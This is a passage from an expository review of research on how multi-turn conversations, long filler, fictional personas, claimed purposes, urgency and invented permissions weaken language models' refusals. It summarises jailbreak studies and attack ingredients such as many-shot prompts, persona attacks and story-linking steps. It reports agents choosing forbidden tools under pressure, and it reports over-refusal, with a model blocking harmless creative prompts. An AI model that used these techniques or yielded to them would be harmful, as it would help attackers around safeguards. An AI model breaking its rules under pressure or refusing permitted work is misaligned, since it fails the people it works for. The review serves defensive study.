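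In *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), a summary for general readers, Anthropic wrote that limiting the context window would be the simplest way to prevent the attack entirely, but that it wanted to keep the benefits of long inputs. It had more success changing the prompt before the model reads it. In one test, warnings placed before and after the prompt cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 2%. Anthropic also said it had put some countermeasures in place. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) reproduced the power law on Llama-3.1-8B, so the pattern was not limited to models from 2023.

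The power law is ambiguous evidence for the accumulation hypothesis, though, because every added example both lengthens the prompt and gives one more demonstration of an assistant complying. One experiment by Anil and colleagues suggests that content matters. When the final request concerned deception, examples drawn only from the discrimination category failed, but examples from every category except deception worked about as well as examples on deception itself. The subject of the examples therefore made a large difference, although it didn't have to match the request.

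### Long stretches of filler

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, separated the effect of prompt length from that of the number of examples. They built prompts of up to 128,000 tokens from harmful exchanges of different sizes, so that a full-length prompt contained 128, 512 or 2,048 of them. The attacks' success depended mainly on prompt length. They then replaced the harmful exchanges with harmless questions and answers, which worked as well or better, especially on Llama models. Meaningless placeholder text also matched or beat the harmful examples on those models.

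The result with placeholder text is the strongest evidence for an effect of length, because such text contains no story, argument or example of a model complying. Kim and colleagues also found no consistent advantage for a mix of topics, which conflicts with the earlier finding that examples must be diverse. They suggest that the source of the examples may explain the difference. Theirs came from public datasets, whereas Anil's team had a model without safety training write new ones. The two groups also tested different models.

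The main tests, however, began with a hostile instruction that tried to turn the model against its safety training. In a preliminary test with harmful examples and a safe instruction, the models mostly refused, and the attacks' success rate rose mainly near the maximum length. All the tests with filler used the hostile instruction, so they don't show what effect filler would have without it. The success rate rose early, at lengths an ordinary conversation can reach, then fell, and rose again towards 128,000 tokens, which means that added length didn't always weaken refusals.

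The study is also small in some respects. Kim and colleagues used 50 harmful requests, chosen because several models refused them when asked directly, and ran each experiment five times with the examples in a different order. Nearly all the models were from the open Llama and Qwen families. The researchers left out most commercial models because built-in filters would have interfered, and the one they included, Gemini 1.5 Pro, is now several generations old. The results show that length can weaken refusals, but they reveal little about how large the effect is in current commercial systems.

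### Losing the thread without an attacker

Models also get worse at ordinary tasks when information arrives over several turns. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) split complete instructions for tasks such as writing code and solving arithmetic problems into pieces, which a simulated user revealed at most one per turn. Across 15 models and six kinds of task, performance fell by an average of 39% compared with receiving the whole instruction at once. To check whether the rewording caused the drop, they also gave models all the pieces in a single message. If a model succeeds on that version but fails when the same pieces come one by one, the failure comes from spreading them over several turns.

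The drop already appeared in two-turn conversations, so length is unlikely to be the cause. Laban and Hayashi trace it to what the models wrote earlier in the conversation. The models guessed at missing details, offered a full solution too early, and kept relying on it after new information had shown it to be wrong. Most of the drop was in reliability. A model's best attempts over several turns were only a little worse than its best attempts in a single turn, but the gap between its best and worst attempts grew considerably.

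The study measured the quality of answers, not refusals. But an assistant can break a rule in the same way even when no one is attacking it. For example, a customer asks about returning a kettle, and the assistant assumes the purchase was recent and says a refund is fine. Two turns later, the customer mentions buying it 45 days ago, which is past the shop's return deadline. If the assistant doesn't correct its first answer, it will break the shop's rule. If refusals also become less reliable over several turns, which Laban and Hayashi did not test, that would help an attacker who needs only one lapse.

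OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that "as the back-and-forth grows, parts of the model's safety training may degrade". In the company's example, ChatGPT may correctly point to a hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages over a long period it might give an answer that goes against its safeguards. The model's parameters don't change during a conversation, so "degrade" here means that the safety training has less effect on the reply.

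This admission is credible because OpenAI can see far more long conversations than any outside researcher and had little to gain from making it. But it includes no measurements and cannot show whether length or content is responsible. When someone talks to a chatbot about despair for weeks, the conversation gets longer, but its tone also changes and it includes more personal history. OpenAI's later work addresses both length and content. In *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations*, OpenAI estimated that an updated model gave undesired responses 65% to 80% less often across several mental health areas. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* also reports OpenAI's claim that the model was over 95% reliable in longer, more challenging conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May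 2026) describes updates that detect subtle or changing signs of risk over time, which treats the content of earlier messages as part of the solution.

### How the two could work together

Length and content may also reinforce each other. In the tests by Kim and colleagues, the content was a hostile instruction, and the length of the filler influenced whether it worked. To test how the two combine, a study would need to end four kinds of conversation with the same request: short and neutral, short with a build-up, long and neutral, and long with a build-up. The two long conversations would weaken refusals equally if only length mattered, and the two with a build-up would do so if only content mattered. A particularly high success rate for the long build-up would mean that length makes persuasive turns more effective. Li and colleagues tested short build-ups and Kim and colleagues tested long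 filler, but they used different models and requests, so their results cannot be combined to make this comparison.

The uncertainty about very long contexts hardly matters in the kettle example, because ten turns about a refund come to a few thousand tokens at most. In conversations that short, the evidence that content matters more than length is fairly strong. The gradual approach beat repetition by at least 35 points on every model tested, and attacks still worked with half their history removed. Length is a more serious concern when a customer pastes in long documents or an assistant works through hundreds of tool results in one session, because the context can then grow to 100,000 tokens without anyone having planned an attack.

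## How does an established story change the way a later request is read?

A later request doesn't have to state who is speaking, for what purpose, or what words like "it" or "the next one" refer to, because the established story already supplies this. In the staff-training story, suppose the customer names the assistant's character Sam and describes the kettle order on Sam's desk. The last message, "Go ahead, Sam," mentions no refund, date or rule and means almost nothing on its own, but after the earlier turns it is a request for a refund that the shop forbids.

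A safety filter that checks only the latest message would find nothing wrong with "go ahead." But the model has to work out what the phrase refers to before it can act, so the missing details don't explain why it complies. The story may lead the model to classify the refund as acceptable, or it may make the model less likely to refuse a request it still classifies as forbidden.

### Fiction, roles and claimed purposes

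Fiction makes the answer seem like only part of a story. If a customer asks a shop's assistant for a scene in which a clerk refunds an old kettle, writing it costs the shop nothing, but the shop loses money if the assistant issues an actual refund to make the scene realistic. Dangerous information is like the actual refund, because a working procedure still works when a character recites it.

An assigned role changes who seems to be answering. The shop's rule applies to its assistant, but the customer has asked the assistant to answer as Sam, who is generous in the story. A model answering in Sam's voice will tend to write what Sam would say. Developers train models to play roles, so a model can't treat every role as a warning sign.

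A claimed purpose changes who seems to be asking. The customer might claim to be a trainer who will reverse the refund this evening. Such a claim is presented as fact and may be false, whereas users openly make up fictions and roles. A request for fiction often implies a purpose too, namely that the user wants a scene and not the information in it.

### What a story is worth as evidence

Bayes' rule gives the weight that a claimed purpose deserves:

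$$\frac{P(\text{honest} \mid \text{story})}{P(\text{attacker} \mid \text{story})} = \frac{P(\text{honest})}{P(\text{attacker})} \times \frac{P(\text{story} \mid \text{honest})}{P(\text{story} \mid \text{attacker})}$$

The left side is the odds that the speaker is honest, given that they told the story. The right side multiplies the odds before the story by the ratio of how often honest people tell it to how often attackers do.

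Suppose half the people who ask for late refunds are trainers who will reverse them, and half are customers who will keep the money. If 60% of each group mentions a training exercise, the likelihood ratio is 0.6/0.6, or 1, and the odds stay even. If a model assumes that only 6% of the customers would tell this story, it gets a ratio of 0.6/0.06, or 10 to 1. It would then be 91% confident that the speaker is a trainer, when the true probability is 50%. Its error is to treat a story that anyone can write as evidence. A login that only trainers have would be evidence, because few customers could produce one.

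Longer stories can make the error worse. If a model counts five consistent details as separate pieces of 2-to-1 evidence, it treats them together as 32-to-1 evidence, although a person can invent five as easily as one. Technical vocabulary used to require some knowledge, but now anyone can ask a language model for it. Similarly, Anthropic (2026) writes in its September threat intelligence report that sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind a cyberattack, because AI has improved every stage of the work.

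The ratio can also fall below 1. If only 20% of the trainers explain themselves but 80% of the dishonest customers do, even odds that the speaker is a trainer drop to 1 to 4. This can happen because attackers have a reason to tell whatever story works, while honest people often don't think to explain themselves. Language models may not do this calculation, but we can use it to judge whether a story has moved them too far.

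### A persona kept up for seven turns

*State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied the effect of assigning a model a role for a whole conversation. Its test software, STAR, gives the target model an expert persona suited to the request, rewords the request in milder terms, and keeps the persona in place for up to seven turns. A second language model writes each new message in response to the target's last reply. GPT-4o scores the replies from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counts as a failure of the target's safety training. (This Li is not the lead author of *SoK*.)

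On requests from HarmBench, the failure rate was 94.5% for GPT-4o, 74.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 96.1% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 89.0% for Llama-3-8B and 85.5% for Llama-3-70B. All five models are now old. The study describes a set of 50 requests, but one run over 50 requests can only give even percentages, so these figures must come from repeated runs or a larger set. GPT-4o also graded its own replies. The single-message attacks in the same comparison succeeded less often, at 12.5% to 70.5% on GPT-4o, but they used other techniques, so the gap doesn't measure what the persona or the conversation added.

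The ablations, which removed one part of the attack at a time, are more informative. These tests used Llama-3-8B and the 100 requests in JailbreakBench, on which the complete attack had succeeded 94% of the time. The last column below is 94% minus each drop.

| Part removed | Drop in percentage points | Success rate left |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation history | 25.5 | 68.5% |
| Retries after a setback | 19.7 | 74.3% |
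| Assigned role | 17.8 | 76.2% |
| Control of the pace by feedback | 14.7 | 79.3% |
| Milder wording | 11.6 | 82.4% |

Accumulated history mattered most to the attack, and Li, Zhang and colleagues conclude that the attack fundamentally relies on it. But without that history, the attack became a series of separate single messages and still succeeded about two times in three. On this model, a persona, careful wording and several tries accounted for most of the attack's success. The role itself added 17.8 points, which is substantial but less than the headline failure rates might suggest.

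In another experiment, the researchers kept the final request fixed and changed only the story before it. Compliance fell when they shuffled the scenes and when they cut each scene to 30% or 50% of its length. Keeping only the last two scenes led to less compliance than keeping only the last one, perhaps because the second-to-last scene referred to earlier material that had been cut. The drop after shuffling shows that the same scenes lead to less compliance when they no longer form a story, but it doesn't show that a gradual build-up is necessary, because shuffling also makes the story less coherent.

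Adding a refusal to the history lowered compliance wherever it was placed, most of all when it came late or replaced the opening scene. This also affects the main results, because STAR replaced the target's refusals in the stored history with harmless text. An attacker must be able to edit the stored conversation to do that, so the failure rates overstate what someone using an ordinary chat window could achieve.

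Real users' logs also suggest that refusals carry over to later turns. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026) examined story requests that people had sent to chatbots. Some users sent a refused request again, both in the same conversation and in a new one. These repeated requests got past the refusal 7% of the time in the same conversation and 28% of the time in the new one. When users attempted a jailbreak within a series of related prompts, the first attempt was in the opening prompt 83.1% of the time, so most of these users apparently did not build up to it.

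### Where the refusal signal goes

The internal measurements in the role-play study also suggest that the opening turn has the largest effect. A model represents each token it processes as a long list of numbers, called its *hidden state*. Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that refusals depend largely on one direction in the space of these states, and that suppressing it stops a model from refusing. Li, Zhang and colleagues measured how far the states of Llama-3-8B lay along this direction. In the final layer, the value was 2.35 for the plain harmful request, 0.13 after the first turn of the attack, 0.08 after the second and −0.008 after the third.

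About 94% of the drop therefore came in the first turn, when the persona and the milder wording were introduced together, so the measurement can't separate their effects. The result is more consistent with the story affecting the model immediately than with it gradually weakening refusals. The researchers also found that the model's states at the names of invented characters were especially informative about whether it would comply, and they suggest that a name anchors the role. This finding is a correlation, and they did not report testing the suggestion by changing only the names.

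In an appendix, Li, Zhang and colleagues interpret the results in Bayesian terms, with safety training as a prior belief in favour of refusing and each consistent turn as evidence against it. They offer this as a way of thinking about the behaviour and do not claim that models carry out the inference. If the interpretation is roughly right, the models make the same mistake as in the refund calculation, because they count these turns as evidence even though an invented persona gives no information about the user.

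Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, tested whether a role makes a harmful request look harmless to the model. They used single messages in which the request was stated openly. For each harmful request, they wrote a benign version with the same topic, grammatical form and type of output, then placed both in the same role-play text. They compared the model's hidden states for the two versions to measure how strongly it separates harmful from benign, both at the request and at the markers just before the reply.

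When the role-play succeeded, the difference between the twin requests was still strong at the request but weaker at the start of the reply. Across three model families, the models could therefore still distinguish the requests, but the distinction had less influence on whether they refused. Reversing selected internal changes restored refusals, which is stronger evidence of causation than a correlation. The result may not apply to "Go ahead, Sam", where the request is vague and the model has to infer its meaning from earlier turns.

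Chowdhury and colleagues also divided the role-play text into a persona, a scenario and closing instructions, and tested all eight combinations while keeping the wording constant. The effect of each part depended on which others were present, and a part that had little effect alone could have a large one when combined with others. A persona therefore doesn't weaken refusals by a fixed amount. In the kettle story, Sam's name might have no effect until the customer adds the training exercise.

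### The steps that hold a story together

The connections between the parts of a story also seem to matter. In *SoK*, Li and colleagues studied ActorAttack, an automated method that prepares several lines of conversation towards the same goal and links the steps in each line through a chain of reasoning. They varied the number of lines and, separately, removed the reasoning between steps, testing the attack on DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B.

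More lines of conversation raised the success rate on all three models, but each additional line helped less than the one before. Extra tries would produce this pattern even if no line were especially persuasive. Removing the connecting steps sharply cut the success rate on all three models, and the researchers consider those steps the main mechanism of the attack. In the kettle example, the customer would use these steps to explain that clerks practise on real orders, that the kettle is a suitable order, and that a refund completes the exercise. Without them, the customer mentions an exercise and a kettle, then asks for money without explaining the connection.

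The ablation covers a single attack method, and removing the reasoning also removes text that may have supported the request in other ways. Still, its result agrees with the result of shuffling scenes in the role-play study. In both cases, researchers kept much of the story's material but disrupted the connections between its parts, and the models complied less often.

### Fictional framing on newer models

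Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2026), in *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales*, placed harmful requests inside 40 hand-written short stories and tested 26 models with single messages. They report an average attack success rate of 71.3%, with averages of 47.5% for the Claude models and about 91% for Qwen and Llama models. Requests about manipulation succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 51.5% for requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

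These numbers don't isolate the effect of fiction. The researchers predicted that the stories would succeed more often than plain requests, but they compared the stories with harmful requests written as poems, which had succeeded 62% of the time in an earlier study. Each story also came with an analytical task, which could have weakened refusals by itself. The 71.3% figure appears again as the overall rate in a breakdown labelled as covering the ten best-performing prompts, so the average for all 40 may be lower.

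More recent Claude models did much better against standard framings. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested them with 7,826 harmful requests and counted an attack as successful only if at least four of five judge models agreed. Fixed templates, including a well-known role-play prompt, an encyclopedia framing, codes and ciphers, succeeded 0.17% of the time on Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Fable 5. Rewriting each request as a single persuasive message, with appeals such as authority, role-play or a hypothetical case, succeeded 3.00% of the time on Opus 4.8, 0.42% on Fable 5 and 7.63% on Fable 5.1.

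Fable 5.1 is the newest of the three, so resistance to framing doesn't automatically improve with each release. But Franco used a different attacker model against it, which may explain part of the gap. His figures are also hard to compare with the 47.5% in the story experiment, because the requests, judges and Claude versions all differ. Developers may have trained newer models against familiar templates, and a template that thousands of people have copied is easier to recognise than a new hand-written story. Neither study included a story that continued over several turns.

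Even on Fable 5.1, persuasion succeeded 45.6% of the time for requests about psychological manipulation, far above its overall rate. Manipulation also had the highest rate in the story experiment. The harmful output in this area is often persuasive writing, which closely resembles what a novelist or teacher might want.

*DeflectBench* (2026) shows that a claimed purpose can change what a model writes as well as whether it refuses. It tested four models on writing arguments that contain rhetorical fallacies, framing the same task in seven ways. When asked directly, Claude refused 37.6% of the time and GPT 32.8%, while the other two models never refused. When the prompt gave coaching as the purpose, refusal rates were near zero for all four. The subject of the argument mattered less than the framing, with average refusal rates ranging only from 19.3% to 30.3% across 80 claims.

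Some of these answers should not be counted as successful attacks. When the stated purpose was coaching, 89.2% to 99.1% of the answers labelled the fallacies as fallacies, which is what a debate coach needs. A propagandist could delete the labels, but would gain little because such an argument is easy to write anyway. The models adapted their answers to the stated purpose, which seems reasonable for such a minor harm.

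### People whose stories are true

Novelists, teachers and security staff often have a good reason for a request that looks bad without context. In the user logs studied in *The Garden of Forking Prompts*, models answered most story prompts, refusing about 23% of those with explicit content and only 1.9% of the others. When a refusal is wrong, an explanation may not help. *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026) reports that Fable 5 blocked four harmless creative prompts as "violative cyber content" during tests of AI tools for interactive fiction, and that repeated attempts led to the same result.

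A true story can even make a model more likely to refuse. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) reports that unverifiable claims of legal authority made four small open models refuse harmless requests more often. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) found the same for security staff who said they had authorisation. It suggests that this may happen because an explanation draws attention to how sensitive the request is, or because the models have learned that attackers use the same words.

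The models seem to react to patterns in wording, which they have learned unevenly across languages. The legal claims had a much weaker effect in German than in French, and French-speaking lawyers are unlikely to be so much less honest than German-speaking ones. Learning from attackers' words could still be sound reasoning if attackers tell these stories more often than honest people do, as in the example where the odds fell to 1 to 4. But uneven learning can lead a model to give a story too much weight in one setting and treat it as evidence against the speaker in another.

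A model can also ask for the missing context. In *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), mental health professionals reviewed cases in which a model had refused to help, including one where a user asked where to find methamphetamine. A clinician said she would ask what the person was seeking from it, and imagined a tenant whose landlord would accept the drug in place of rent. That tenant would need help with housing, which neither a refusal nor directions to a dealer would provide. The user could still lie when asked, but the answer can lead the conversation to something the model can safely offer.

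### Requests to refuse whatever the story

How much doubt a model should tolerate depends on what happens if the story is false. Let $B$ be the benefit of an answer to an honest user and $H$ the additional harm it would enable an attacker to do. Answering does more good than harm on average only if

$$\frac{P(\text{honest} \mid \text{story})}{P(\text{attacker} \mid \text{story})} > \frac{H}{B}.$$

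For a list of fallacies, $H$ is small, and even odds that the speaker is honest may be enough. For instructions that could help someone kill thousands of people, $H$ might be a million times $B$, and odds of 1,000 to 1 would be far too low. No story could raise the odds enough, because an attacker can write whatever an honest user can.

Even a verified profession might not be enough to justify helping. According to Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research*, Anthropic stopped several scientists who were using its models to create potential biological weapons. Their expertise was genuine, and it made them more capable of causing harm. A model should therefore refuse to give working help with such weapons, whatever the story. It should also refuse the kettle refund whatever the story, although the stakes are tiny, because the shop's rule makes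 no exception for a customer's purpose.

Fiction rarely needs the details that make an answer dangerous. A thriller can have a convincing laboratory, a frightened chemist and a plot about a stolen sample without including a procedure that would work in real life. The model can assume the user is honest and write the scene, but leave out anything that would do serious harm if the user were lying.

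Security staff are harder to serve this way because they often need the working tool itself. Anthropic acknowledges that activities such as developing an exploit are part of their daily work, and that whether the use is legitimate or harmful depends on who is doing it and under what authorisation. A chat message can't establish who the user is or whether they are authorised. For Fable 5, the company expected to block such actions, including for honest professionals, until it had better ways to limit access to known good actors.

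## Does invented urgency weaken refusals?

Invented urgency can weaken refusals, but the largest measured effect comes from one small model released in 2024, and tests on newer models have found much smaller effects. The studies also test different things. In one study, an early turn states a time limit. In others, the pressure appears next to the request, and the best-known test of deadlines used AI agents that nobody had asked to break a rule.

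### What counts as urgency

A claim of urgency combines a time limit with a loss that follows if the model delays or refuses. The kettle customer's story about tonight's rent payment includes both. A customer who only describes how miserable the kettle has made them is making an emotional appeal rather than claiming urgency, because waiting wouldn't make anything worse. Citing a manager's approval is an appeal to authority, and asking again after each refusal is insistence.

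Researchers who classify persuasion similarly separate urgency from other forms of influence. *Persuasion Index* (2026), a framework for analysing persuasive text, defines scarcity and urgency as limited time or availability and lists them separately from emotional intensity. *Persuasion and Phishing* (2024) lists time and social compliance as separate principles that scammers exploit.

Experiments on urgency need to separate it from insistence, which has an effect of its own. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) tested eight models by repeatedly pressing them to adopt a particular answer. Plain repetition succeeded 15.0% of the time and emotional wording 13.2%. Of the concessions that lasted to the final turn, 84.0% first appeared right after the first push. Refusals may behave differently from the answers tested here, but a fair test of urgency still needs a comparison in which the user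 simply asks again.

### Raising the cost of refusing, or discouraging a check

Urgency could work by making a refusal look expensive. By the previous section's test, a model should answer only if the odds that the speaker is honest exceed $H/B$, the possible harm divided by the benefit. Now suppose that an honest user also faces a loss $L$, and that $q$ is the chance that the forbidden answer would prevent it when nothing safer would. The condition becomes

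$$\frac{P(\text{honest} \mid \text{story})}{P(\text{attacker} \mid \text{story})} > \frac{H}{B + qL}.$$

The user can make $L$ as large as they like by describing a bigger disaster. A model that believes the description will therefore comply with almost any request, which is the danger in OpenAI's example of a warning that thousands will die. But $q$ is harder to fake, because the model can judge from the request itself whether the answer would help. A synthesis that takes days can't save someone who has an hour. Similarly, a card refund usually takes several days to reach a bank account, so it wouldn't cover rent due tonight.

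Urgency could also discourage checking. According to *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models* (2025), cues such as limited time often override rational evaluation in people. A hurried shop clerk, for example, might skip looking up the purchase date. It is less obvious why a language model would skip this check, since a deadline in the user's message doesn't leave it less time to reason, and looking up an order takes it seconds.

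A model could have learned to skip checks on urgent requests without feeling any hurry. In its training text, people often answer urgent requests with quick help. During preference training, raters may also have marked down replies that met an emergency with a question. A clarifying question takes a little of the user's time, but this matters only when the deadline is minutes away. To find out whether urgency discourages checking, researchers would have to count the model's questions and lookups, because the compliance rate would be the same whether urgency works this way or another.

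### A 60-second limit in the first message

*Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) contains the clearest test of an early time limit. The study tried seven principles of persuasion, made known by the psychologist Robert Cialdini, who was part of the team, on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. It used two requests that the model tends to refuse, one to insult the user and one to explain how to synthesise lidocaine, a local anaesthetic. Each persuasive prompt had a control of similar length and tone, and each combination of principle, request and prompt type was run in 1,000 conversations, 28,000 in all. Across all seven principles, average compliance was 33.3% with the control prompts and 72.0% with the persuasive ones.

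| Principle | Insult, control | Insult, persuasion | Lidocaine, control | Lidocaine, persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 31.9% | 72.4% | 4.7% | 95.2% |
| Commitment (a smaller request first) | 18.8% | 100.0% | 0.7% | 100.0% |
| Liking | 28.3% | 49.6% | 99.9% | 99.6% |
| Reciprocity (returning a favour) | 12.2% | 22.5% | 85.4% | 92.3% |
| Scarcity of time | 13.2% | 85.1% | 47.9% | 77.0% |
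| Social proof (others have agreed) | 90.4% | 95.8% | 1.0% | 17.5% |
| Unity (shared identity) | 2.1% | 46.5% | 29.6% | 54.2% |

The scarcity test took two turns. In the first, the user asked for help with an unnamed task and said the model had only 60 seconds or, in the control, infinite time. Meincke and colleagues used the same reply, a general offer of help, in every conversation. The user then made the request itself, without mentioning time. Only the earlier statement about time differed, so it must have caused the rise of 72 points for the insult and 29 for lidocaine.

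People rarely tell an assistant that it has infinite time, however, so the control phrase might itself have lowered compliance. The commitment control offers a rough check because it used the request alone, with no earlier turns. GPT-4o mini complied with the insult request alone 18.8% of the time, close to the 13.2% with infinite time, so the 60-second limit probably caused most of the increase in compliance for insults. It complied with the lidocaine request alone only 0.7% of the time, against 47.9% after the opening exchange with infinite time. For lidocaine, something in the opening other than urgency seems to have mattered more than the time limit. It may be the model's own offer to help, which resembles the prior commitment that raised compliance to 100%.

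The model was also sensitive to wording, with control compliance rates for the same lidocaine question ranging from 0.7% to 99.9%. Meincke and colleagues warn against ranking the principles by their results. When they added three more insults and two more drugs, the average gain fell from 38.7 to 28.4 points. In a pilot on the larger GPT-4o, persuasion raised compliance from 23% to 33%, but those averages exclude 22 of 49 combinations in which the model always complied with the control or never complied at all. Counting those as no gain would reduce the average gain from 10 points to about 6.

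### Smaller effects on newer models

In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, the same team (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) repeated the study with Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all with reasoning switched on. They report that persuasion raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3% across 126,000 conversations about six regulated substances. Scarcity raised it from 54% to 63%, and commitment from 47% to 83%. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's publication, the effects were markedly weaker than in the first study. The tactic was sometimes identified in the models' written reasoning, such as in a remark that the user was trying to flatter them.

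The 9-point gain from scarcity came from a different design than the 60-second test. The researchers put the time limit and the request in one message, written as if one program were calling another that was about to restart. The control used the same format without the countdown, and its 54% compliance rate was more than twice the control rate for authority, liking, reciprocity or unity. The format may therefore have weakened refusals on its own. The researchers also picked substances for which the models sometimes refused and sometimes complied, which makes an effect easier to detect, so the percentages don't describe dangerous requests in general.

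*Obedience to Unsafe Clinical Instructions* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2026) found that urgency had almost no effect. The study gave 20 models hospital cases containing an unsafe order, such as ignoring an allergy alert, and four possible responses, two of them unsafe. It tested six pressures, including urgency, which meant calls for speed and mentions of strained capacity. Without a safety reminder, the models chose an unsafe response 14.3% of the time under no pressure and 16.0% under authority, the strongest of the six, so urgency added at most 1.7 points. These figures need some caution because the study also gives an overall rate of 16.6% without the reminder, higher than the rate for any single condition.

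The multiple-choice format may partly explain the contrast with the 72-point rise. When "confirm the allergy" is listed as an option, the model doesn't have to generate that step itself. If urgency mainly makes models less likely to check, this format would hide most of its effect.

### Agents that choose a forbidden tool

Deadlines also affect AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by calling software tools. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) contains 5,874 simulated tasks in which an agent has a permitted tool and a forbidden one. The agent's instructions name the forbidden tool and describe the damage it does. The permitted tool always returns an error, so the agent must keep failing, give up or use the forbidden tool. The agent then receives up to twelve increasingly pressing messages that apply one of six kinds of pressure, including time, money and the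 threat of replacement.

Averaged over 12 models, agents used the forbidden tool in 18.6% of tasks without pressure and 46.9% with it. But the test with pressure also allowed more turns, up to 156 (13 rounds of 12) instead of 12. We can use the formula for repeated tries to estimate roughly how much the extra rounds could contribute to the increase.

| Model | Without pressure, one round | Calculated for 13 independent rounds | Measured with pressure |
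|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 25.1% | 10.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 37.9% | 12.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 38.7% | 77.8% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.5% | 46.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 99.8% | 79.0% |

Only Gemini 2.0 Flash broke the rule clearly more often than the calculation predicts. The calculation overstates the effect of repetition when tasks differ in difficulty, so pressure may well have affected the other models too. To separate the effects of pressure and repetition, the researchers would need 13 rounds in which the agent receives neutral reminders to continue.

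Sehwag and colleagues do have evidence that the messages themselves mattered. For GPT-4o and one Qwen model, over 90% of forbidden calls came immediately after a pressure message. That timing is weaker evidence than the figure suggests, because an agent that had given up resumed work only when the next message arrived. When asked directly, the models identified the forbidden tool as not allowed in over 99% of cases, so failure to recognize the rule doesn't explain the forbidden calls. Some agents wrote that the benefits outweighed the risks, which fits the idea that pressure makes holding back seem more harmful, although a model's stated reason may not be the real cause of its choice.

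These tests measure whether an agent chooses a forbidden tool when nobody has asked it to, not whether a user can talk a model out of a refusal. In the shop, the equivalent would be a customer who wants a permitted exchange before closing time. The exchange tool keeps failing, so the assistant issues a forbidden refund to finish the job. Sehwag and colleagues call their method a stress test and distinguish it from jailbreaking because their messages don't adapt to the model's replies. The messages also came from increasingly senior sources, from automated notices up to executives, so even the time-pressure series mixed urgency with authority.

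### An experiment that would isolate urgency

Meincke and colleagues' 60-second test comes close to what is needed, because it holds both the model's first reply and the final request fixed. It lacks a neutral opening, a stated loss and a current model. A fuller experiment would vary the time limit and the loss separately, as in this version for the shop:

| Customer's first message | Time limit | Loss |
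|---|---|---|
| Has a question about an order | No | No |
| Needs an answer within the hour | Yes | No |
| Is short of rent money this month | No | Yes |
| Will miss tonight's rent payment | Yes | Yes |

The assistant's first reply and the later refund request would be the same in all four groups. In further groups, the user would ask for the refund with no earlier turn, ask twice without urgency, or express distress without mentioning a loss. Researchers could also insert several ordinary turns before the request to see whether an early claim keeps its effect.

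The neutral opening is essential because almost any earlier turn can change a refusal. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine models on requests made after different kinds of earlier turn. All nine complied less often after answering a related, harmless question, which is the opposite of the commitment result on GPT-4o mini. After refusing an unrelated request, seven models complied less often and the two largest Claude Opus models complied more often.

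Each group would need about 1,100 conversations to give an 80% chance of detecting a rise in compliance from 20% to 25%. These should cover many different requests, because researchers learn little about other requests by repeating one. Graders should record clarifying questions and order lookups as well as refunds. If the loss alone weakened refusals, the apparent harm of refusing would be the likelier explanation. If the time limit alone led the assistant to skip the lookup, that would suggest that time pressure discourages checking.

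### When the emergency is real

Some users who claim an emergency are telling the truth, and a refusal can hurt them. Suppose someone writes that a friend has swallowed too many pills and asks how many are dangerous. A person planning to harm themselves might ask the same thing. A good reply tells the user to call emergency services or a poison line now, however many pills the friend took, and asks whether the friend is awake and breathing. The model can give this reply without verifying the story, because it helps an honest user and doesn't tell someone planning self-harm what dose is dangerous.

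The same approach works in the rent example. The assistant can decline the refund, name a manager, and suggest that the customer call the landlord before the payment fails. This avoids delaying an honest customer without giving money to a dishonest one.

Hospital requests are often urgent, but a drug the patient is allergic to is still dangerous. Omar and colleagues tested a one-sentence reminder to verify or escalate when a choice conflicts with policy or patient safety. In cases based on real discharge notes, it cut unsafe choices from 46.6% to 24.5% across all conditions, a far larger change than any of the six pressures produced. Escalation also allows an exception when an emergency justifies one, because it passes the decision to someone who can examine the patient and has the authority to override the rule.

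An assistant with a narrow job should still respond to danger outside it. A shop can restrict its assistant to orders and refunds, but if a customer writes that the kettle is smoking, the assistant should deal with that before the question of the 30 days. It should tell them to cut the power if they can do so safely, and to call the fire service if the kettle is burning.

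## How do invented rules and permissions weaken refusals?

An invented rule or permission makes a refusal look like a mistake, whereas invented urgency makes it look harmful. If a customer writes that a manager has already approved a late refund, the shop's policy no longer seems to forbid it. Models appear most vulnerable when the right answer depends on a fact they can't check, such as who owns a website. The newest models mostly obey a system prompt that plainly forbids an act, even if a later message claims that someone has allowed it.

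### A rule, a permission and a choice

An *invented rule* is a policy that supposedly requires the model to answer. For example, the customer might write that the shop now requires its assistant to refund any item reported as faulty. An *invented permission* is a claimed exception to the existing rule for this user, such as a manager's approval. An *invented choice* is a claim that the model has only two options, both bad. For example, the customer might insist that the assistant must either pay or break consumer law.

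All three work because a model gets its instructions and its facts from the same stream of text and usually has no other way to check them. An invented rule is plausible because every company that deploys a model writes its own policies, so developers train models to follow unfamiliar rules. Invented permissions are plausible too, because they resemble real ones. Some companies, for example, tell their assistants to trust what users say about their jobs.

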